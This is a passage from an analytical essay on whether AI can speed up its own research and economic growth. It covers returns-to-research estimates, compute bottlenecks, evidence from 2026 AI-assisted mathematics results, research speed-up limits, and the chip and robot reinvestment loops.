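The estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, and the result for language models depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas the number of AIs doing research might grow a thousandfold. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would produce almost instant progress, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

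Another weakness of the equation is that it assumes enough weaker researchers can match any stronger one. Tadepalli points out that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the number of AI researchers a given stock of chips can run from the share of research tasks AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough for AI to keep improving AI. Running more copies of a limited system still leaves the remaining tasks to a fixed number of people, and making the system more capable without making it more efficient spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

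Tadepalli pooled four measures of efficiency and estimated that it improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The resulting returns are 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. Returns on this measure are 3.45, which passes the test comfortably, although the interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values that would fail.

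Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of simulations. The ability of AI systems to do more and more research tasks therefore doesn't establish that the loop will accelerate unless running them also becomes much cheaper. The model leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. It also leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments.

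### More researchers with the same chips

AIs doing research would need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million extra AI researchers might come up with far more ideas than there are chips to test. Research effort would then stop rising in proportion to the number of researchers, and r being above 1 would no longer be enough for progress to accelerate.

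The elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing for experiments determines how serious this is. If it is above 1, enough careful thought can replace experiments, and r above 1 is still the right condition. If it is below 1, even unlimited thought can't raise research effort past a ceiling set by the number of chips. Acceleration could then continue forever only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

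When the elasticity is exactly 1, adding researchers always helps, but less than proportionally. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Only the remaining third of research effort would respond to extra researchers, so r has to be multiplied by a third. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. This adjustment alone moves all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

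A ceiling set by computing could still leave room for a lot of progress, but how much depends heavily on the elasticity. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. In the same formula, if thinking and experiments have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to twofold.

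Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing per researcher rose when computing got cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A larger rise means that computing and researchers are better substitutes.

In their first version, the input is computing power itself. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity is 2.58. On this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

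The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so it counts the number of experiments near the size of a company's biggest training run. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies still did not switch from experiments to researchers, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

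The two versions reach opposite conclusions from the same spending because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Choosing between them requires knowing whether small experiments can keep standing in for large ones. Learning from experiments a thousandth the size of the biggest run helps little if researchers can't keep reducing that fraction, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, and the self-improvement loop needs that number to keep growing.

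The data are too weak to decide. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, a later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, attributes 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

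The first estimate is not secure either. The elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. An elasticity of 0.89 is far from zero, but any value below 1 means that computing eventually becomes a bottleneck.

Forethought's main answer to the objection is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments that reach a given level of capability. Because both inputs double, neither limits the other, and r above 1 is again sufficient. This answer works if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. It fails if every important test needs a large share of the chips used in the biggest training run, because better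 algorithms then improve the tests and the final model equally without increasing the number of tests a company can run.

Software progress may have depended on growing hardware in another way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models of three designs at different scales: a modern Transformer, the design behind today's leading models; a Transformer without the main improvements since 2017; and an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. The newer methods helped more at larger scales. According to Tadepalli's summary, the study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

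This is a serious problem for estimates of r, because they credit software with progress that might not have happened without more chips. If only the gains that work at any scale counted, Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 would fall to about 0.1. That is probably too low, since a company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips could still use methods that suit large scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies kept adding chips, so they looked for methods that work best with more of them and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for those other methods. Nobody knows how much they would find, and we can't tell from the historical record, because no leading company has had to work with a fixed stock.

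### Whether the current loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 in March 2026, so the top score rose by more than eight points in seven months.

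Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort per point) × (extra points from better algorithms) > 1

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r, the returns to research, equal to 1. They estimate the last number from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. This gives 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To produce the next doubling of efficiency, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must add 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort.

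Nobody has measured how much each point adds to research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold. To reach it, the 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12.

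In other words, each unit of improvement that goes into the loop produces about 0.56 units of further improvement. This amplifies improvements from outside the loop but is too little to sustain an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from staff judging their own productivity, and faster engineering doesn't speed up experiments to the same extent. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point.

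However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the later points may have raised productivity much more than the earlier ones. For example, suppose productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would be the same, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 17 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, so their result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

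The threshold also depends on the returns to research, which are disputed. If they are 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, each point would need to add only about 8 percent, and the current 9 percent would be enough. If they are 0.83, the estimate from computer chess, each point would need to add more than 18 percent. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore much less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 percent makes it look.

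### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them slower. The result is a warning against relying on impressions, but the systems studied are now well behind the best. Cunningham and colleagues cite more recent evidence from "When AI Builds Itself", a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The essay reports that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a crude measure, because AI makes it easy to write long programs whether or not anyone needs them.

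Favaro and Clark also compared decisions made by people and Claude in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This matters more than the volume of code, because judging what to try next was expected to be one of the last parts of research that AI could take over. A 64 percent success rate is still not high enough to make human researchers unnecessary.

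In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI labour increasingly valuable, but it could still be getting less from each extra dollar it spends on that labour.

METR measured such diminishing returns directly in a July 2026 study. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. A further 1 percent improvement by people cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly gather everything within reach, then gain little by searching further. However, the result comes from one small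 task and a single run, and a more capable agent could find improvements that these agents missed.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by half, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A few months of unusually fast progress wouldn't be enough to tell a spurt from the start of an explosion. Progress might also accelerate only on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, and not in broader abilities.

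### The acceleration of 2026

Some of the clearest evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models, before any later training, predict OpenAI code that they have not seen. The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards.

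Pretraining loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

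More computing alone is unlikely to explain such a change. Under the usual scaling laws, each time training computing is multiplied by a given factor, the loss falls by no more than it did the time before. The training computing of notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If OpenAI had been following that trend and only computing had changed, it would have had to multiply its training computing by at least 4^7, or about 16,000, in a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast, which would have taken more chips than any company could have bought.

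But OpenAI may not have been following the trend. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, nearly as much as four years of progress at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year. OpenAI's base models must therefore have improved very little for a long time after GPT-4. Part of the acceleration could come from the company delaying an increase in the size of its training runs while it spent years working on other things. The rate of 0.156 a year is also based on less than a year of data.

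Better methods probably account for a large part of the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who thinks gains in computing efficiency are a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. But human researchers also find more efficient methods, and the loss figures look the same whoever found them. Separating AI's contribution from that of human researchers would require OpenAI to publish how much computing it used to train each model and which improvements AI contributed.

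OpenAI appears to expect AI's largest contribution to come later. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. It would be odd to describe this as a future possibility if AI had already caused most of the acceleration in 2026. The loss figures show that progress sped up and that better methods are a likely cause, but they don't show that AI's improvement of AI has become self-sustaining.

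Other sceptics accept that AI is improving extremely fast and ask why so little else has changed. The economics newsletter Noahpinion argues that artificial general intelligence has arrived and an intelligence explosion has begun, yet the world remains much the same apart from a boom in data centres. This is a good objection to claims that superintelligence would transform everything as soon as it existed. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up its own improvement inside AI companies, which could continue for some time before other firms changed how they work. For the wider economy to accelerate too, AI would have to produce new ideas in many other fields.

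## Whether AI can produce the ideas that growth needs

In the growth equations, an idea counts only if it lets an economy produce more from the same inputs. Solving a stated problem, however hard, is not enough to do that. Somebody first has to choose a problem whose answer would be useful, and somebody later has to turn the answer into a product or a better way of working. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that new ideas will keep facing barriers to implementation even if AI supplies a great many of them. AI became very good at solving stated problems in 2026, but there is much less evidence about how well it can do the other two steps.

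### Results in mathematics

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where two ideas might be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians said that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

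Claude therefore did a large part of the solving, but it didn't choose the problem. Riemann had stated it, the Clay Mathematics Institute had put a million-dollar prize on it, and Alpöge had been drawn to it since student days. It is also hard to name a product that needed the proof, since anyone who wanted to rely on the hypothesis could already assume it was true. If the proof ever raises output, it will probably be because its methods work on other problems. People would first have to find those methods in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. A shorter version followed within days, but it was still 76,000 lines long.

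Matrix multiplication is more obviously connected to output, because computers do it constantly and language models consist largely of it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a 111-page machine-generated preprint that OpenAI released on 24 November. The preprint presents a proof that the work needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25, and that no method can do better. Maier reports that a computer has checked part of the proof. The best known exponent was previously about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

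For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps by about two-thirds if nothing else changed. But the exponent describes only how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the matrix. Earlier record-breaking methods had so much fixed overhead that ordinary methods were faster on any matrix a computer could hold. If somebody finds a practical version of the new method, it would reduce the computing needed to run AI. The proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25 is less useful, but it would stop researchers from looking for one.

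People had picked out this problem too, more than fifty years earlier, and people also did some of the follow-up work. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and before the end of that month Shpilka (2026) explained it and wrote out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

AI's success on famous math problems is poor evidence about whether it can choose what to work on, because mathematicians had already chosen those problems. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and Claude is more direct evidence, but it covers only AI research. An AI that could solve almost any clearly stated problem would be enormously valuable even if people had to state all the problems, but its contribution to growth would depend on how many useful problems people could state clearly enough.

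### Narrow and broad abilities

A computer can quickly check a proof or a program, but not most other work. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model reflects this difference by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output across the economy. Better algorithms may also improve AI's broad abilities, but in this version the self-improvement loop depends only on the narrow ones.

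Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate with little effect on the economy. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If the first doubling adds 8 points to some measure of broad ability, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2, broad ability rises by a steady 8 points a year. If the benefit of each doubling shrank faster than that, growth in broad ability would slow even as the algorithms accelerated. Growth in broad ability would speed up only if the time per doubling shrank faster than the benefit.

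Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the benefit might shrink. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling could be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but the data needed to reach the same level in other practical work might not exist. They also call their clean division between these kinds of work a strong simplification. The narrow group of tasks could include much of mathematics and programming, so the effect on the economy would be very uneven, and progress on those tasks might eventually spill over into work that is harder to check.

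The Riemann proof makes narrow acceleration more plausible. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. A great deal of economically useful work is testable in principle, but how quickly and cheaply people can run a test may matter more than whether one exists. Researchers can test a drug or a new variety of wheat, for example, but a clinical trial takes years and a crop takes a season to grow.

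### The slow steps in research

Slow tests also limit how much intelligence can speed up a single research project. Suppose a project needs five months of thinking followed by five months of laboratory work. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months instead of ten. Even if AI does the thinking instantly, the project takes five months, so AI can at most double the project's speed unless it also shortens the laboratory work.

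Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works this out for research in general. His model divides research into many tasks, some of which machines do and some of which people do, and a laboratory spends a fixed budget on them. The laboratory can gain more than the simple example suggests, because it can move money. If half the budget went on thinking and AI made the thinking free, the laboratory could spend everything on experiments. Progress would be four times as fast: twice as fast because the thinking takes no time, and twice as fast again because the laboratory could afford twice as much experimental work. With bottlenecks of the strength that Jones thinks typical, the general limit is:

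largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of spending on tasks where AI is not unlimited)²

About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. If AI became infinitely good at everything in that third, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which AI can't replace. If AI could do only half of what that third pays for, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

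Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table shows Jones's limits when AI is infinitely good at all machine tasks and also takes over some human tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones calls AI transformative in a field if it makes progress there ten times as fast. By Jones's formula, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to do this, however capable it was. If it took over 80 percent of them, it would only need to be about ten times as productive as today's machines. Expanding the range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than making it excel at a few.

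The squaring in the formula comes from a 2019 estimate by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They studied how results varied with the people on a team, not with the machines, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones adds that a computer can do in a minute a calculation for a large statistical analysis that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not improved nearly as much. This is suggestive, but if ideas were getting harder to find over the same period, progress might have slowed badly without computers.

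Jones expects AI to speed up progress much more in some fields than in others. Thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, so very capable AI could speed up progress there enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments are a large share of the work, so the gains could be modest. The mathematics breakthroughs of 2026 fit this prediction, but they are little evidence of what AI can do in chemistry.

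These figures also describe only the initial speed-up, part of which wears off as ideas get harder to find. But even a modest gain would matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that after 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times higher with productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year, compared with about 15 times higher at 1.8 percent.

### AI in laboratory science

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known case of AI in biology. It produced very large gains at a task that had taken a lot of laboratory work, and its developers won a Nobel Prize. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers design drugs that act on it, so the route to higher output is clear. But Jones thinks such gains do not speed up drug design much overall, because a drug must also be tested in cells, animals and people.

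*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews other evidence from pharmaceutical research. AI sped up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in companies whose staff knew enough to filter out false leads. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in a chapter for a 2025 workshop, also emphasise scientists' expertise, because AI's abilities are so uneven across scientific tasks. The pharmaceutical studies date from 2021 and 2024, so they may understate what current systems can do without experts. Still, they suggest that a tool that proposes many candidates is most useful to people who can tell which ones to test.

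### Whether AI widens or narrows the search

AI could give an economy more ideas but narrow their range if researchers all used similar tools and pursued similar questions. AI systems work best where data are plentiful, so they may draw scientists towards subjects that others have already explored. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, rather than where he dropped them, because the light is better there.

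According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. The narrowing is small compared with the difference in output. However, early adopters may have been more productive anyway, and three times as many papers need not contain three times as many ideas. Most of the period was also before modern language models.

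Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect, increasing basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown relative to those whose structures were already available. The two findings are compatible because an AI tool can pull researchers towards well-studied subjects if it needs existing data, but make neglected subjects easier to study if it supplies missing data.

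Theory doesn't settle which effect will be stronger as AI improves. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, companies choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combining very different ideas fails more often but leads to bigger innovations when it succeeds. AI makes these combinations easier, so companies at first try more of them. But AI also helps their competitors, so each innovation earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may go back to small, safe improvements. In two models by the economist Joshua Gans, the order is reversed. Moderately capable AI encourages incremental work, and only very capable AI encourages novel research.

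Growth depends on the number of innovations as well as their size. In the simulations by Bazzichi and colleagues, knowledge can grow faster even while companies become more cautious, because small improvements arrive so often. Knowledge growth slows only if companies become cautious quickly enough. In Gans's models, very capable AI can even slow growth by encouraging exploration, because the new discoveries lie further apart. A narrower range of research therefore doesn't by itself show that growth will slow.

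### Whether growth needs understanding

Many mathematicians worry that producing answers ever faster could destroy the process through which they refine and share new ideas. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expressed this fear in a declaration that appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying those insights and methods until they reached textbooks, and some eventually became tools that everybody uses.

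Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn from working on problems, even when they fail. As a child, Gowers failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but while trying discovered patterns in sequences of numbers that made later lessons much easier. Gowers declined to sign the letter partly because many good mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end.

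Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, is less sympathetic, arguing that the famous prize problems had been open for decades, so most of the benefits of struggling with them should have arrived already. Gans adds that mathematicians did not complain when Grigori Perelman solved one of them alone. This answers only part of the medallists' objection, because they also care about what happens after a problem is solved, and people could study Perelman's proof.

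Growth often requires knowing only that an idea works, not why. A programmer can use a faster multiplication routine without knowing why it is faster. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and sees no reason to treat machine-checked proofs differently.

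Understanding matters more when someone has to find the next use for an idea. A person who knows why a method works can often tell where else it would work and how to improve it. This is a reason to think growth needs understanding, but AI might be able to supply it instead of humans. M. Levent Doğan, the other contributor to *Proofs and Prompts*, questions the assumption that AI will become superb only at proving theorems. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects fewer people to know the main insights of economics once AI can supply the answers. He finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits to economic science.

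Shpilka's explanation of the matrix method shows that people can still do this work quickly for some results. A proof of 17 million lines is far harder to explain. If AI can find the reusable methods in such proofs, or apply them elsewhere itself, those methods could contribute to growth long before most mathematicians understand them.

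## Turning output into more chips, power and machines

Ideas make an economy richer, but it gets more AI only if people spend some of the extra output on chips, data centers, electricity and, eventually, robots. A chip may never earn back its price, a chip factory takes about two years to build, and a power company may have no spare capacity. These costs and delays affect the speed of the feedback loop between AI and economic growth as much as the AI's abilities do.

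### Four loops with different speeds

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, so the same chips run better AI.

In the chip-design loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). Existing factories then produce faster chips, which run more and better AI to work on the next design. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them, so the number of chips grows even if their design stays the same.

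In a fourth, wider loop, robots build more robots, along with the factories and power stations those robots need. Chips are only one of the many products this loop has to make.

| Loop | What grows | Slowest step | Chance of accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | What each chip can do | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip design | Performance of new chips | Adapting factories and printing chips, many months | 65% |
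| Chip production | Number of chips | Building chip factories, about 2 years | 80% |
| Robots and factories | Number of workers and machines | Expanding whole supply chains, years at first | No estimate |

The percentages are Forethought's rough guesses. Forethought assumes that AI has already automated all the work in the loop, and leaves out the effects of regulation and war. It gives the slower loops better odds because they can grow by copying robots and factories, which is more dependable than discovering new ideas, the only way the software loop can grow. An acceleration that needed chip factories could therefore start slowly and still become very fast.

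Research on chip design has also produced very large returns in the past, which is why hardware research has the largest weight in the threshold for explosive growth. Todd reports in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about 4 doublings of investment for 20 doublings of performance. But chip research also needs laboratories and test runs in real factories, and AI could supply only the thinking. Forethought expects a smaller return on thinking alone, but still more than one doubling of performance for each doubling of effort.

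AI will probably automate the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies can record everything their own programmers do and train on it, but chip engineers pass much of what they know to one another in person, and chip production needs robots that can work all along the supply chain.

### What a chip has to earn

Suppose a company spends all the profit from its chips on more chips. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At that price, the company would pay about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, including the building.

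Now assume, purely for illustration, that each chip brings in $60,000 a year and costs $20,000 a year to run. The remaining $40,000, a margin of two-thirds, buys 0.8 of another chip. Chips also break and become obsolete, at a rate of about 30 percent a year according to *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an Epoch AI model of automation. The stock therefore grows at this rate:

growth rate = (yearly profit per chip / price of a chip) − depreciation

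In this example, the growth rate is 0.8 − 0.3, or 50 percent a year. With continuous reinvestment, the number of chips doubles in about 17 months. The table shows what happens if revenue or prices change while running costs stay at $20,000.

| Case | Revenue per chip | Price of a chip | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 17 months |
| Revenue falls by a quarter | $45,000 | $50,000 | 20% | 42 months |
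| Price rises by half | $60,000 | $75,000 | 23% | 36 months |
| Both happen | $45,000 | $75,000 | 3% | 21 years |
| Price falls by half | $60,000 | $25,000 | 130% | 6 months |

If revenue falls by a quarter, the stock of chips takes more than twice as long to double, because running costs and depreciation don't fall with it. At $35,000 of revenue, the profit would only just replace worn-out chips, and the stock would stop growing. A one-year delay between earning the money and switching on the new chips would also lengthen the doubling time, from 17 months to 28 in the starting case.

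Revenue per chip could rise or fall as the number of chips grows. Customers buy the most valuable uses first, so extra chips go to less valuable ones. Todd expects the chip loop to gradually stop without robots, once everybody has so much expert advice that another chip cannot earn back its cost. But companies can also use extra chips to train better AI, which is worth more per hour. If doubling a company's chips more than doubles its revenue, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even at a constant chip price.

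Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run inside a single company without visibly affecting GDP, and that this is clearly already happening. By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so revenue per unit of computing has held steady or risen. This is some evidence for the loop, but it doesn't establish that the extra chips caused the extra revenue, because algorithms also improved over those years and many customers were only beginning to use AI.

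### Investment that looks ahead

Real companies don't wait for profits before they buy chips. They borrow against profits they expect, and a simple reinvestment rule leaves this out. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts it in. The model works in four steps:

1. Spending buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software.
2. Some chips train AI. The more computing goes into training, the larger the share of work tasks AI can do.
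3. The other chips run AI workers on those tasks, and together with people, machines and land they produce output.
4. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption now and investment in more chips, research and ordinary machines, choosing whatever gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

In the fourth step, the planner may spend heavily on chips that earn almost nothing today, because they bring forward the date when AI can do most work. Three features of *GATE* restrain this spending. Chips lose 30 percent of their value each year. Better chip designs improve only chips not yet bought, unlike better software, which improves every chip already running. And in a fast build-out, doubling the pace more than quadruples the cost.

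Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 would still have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The reasoning is that the world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so if having full automation one year earlier were worth even half of that, $25 trillion would be a reasonable price.

Actual spending was far lower. Epoch AI more recently reported that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap by assuming that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, but this hardly changed the result. They then also assumed that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks. Investment in the model fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far above actual spending. They remain unsure what explains the rest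 of the gap, but take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

It could equally be evidence that the model exaggerates what computing can do. In GATE, enough computing can automate every task, and AI can replace a bricklayer without a robot. The default settings produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also leaves out progress in every technology except AI, which pushes its growth estimates down. In *GATE* (2025), its announcement of the model, Epoch AI advises against reading the numbers as precise predictions. The amounts are less credible than the mechanism, by which investors who expect automation to become profitable can start the loop years before it does.

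### How fast an automated industry could double

Money can only buy as many chips as factories can make, so the speed of the robot loop depends on how quickly industry as a whole can copy itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that lets the whole system grow fastest. In the simplest case, if $100 worth of factories, robots and chips can make another $100 worth in a year, and nobody consumes anything, the system doubles every year.

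Today's economy cannot do this because new factories would have no workers. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore also control robots, but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017.

| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
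| Construction delays included | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

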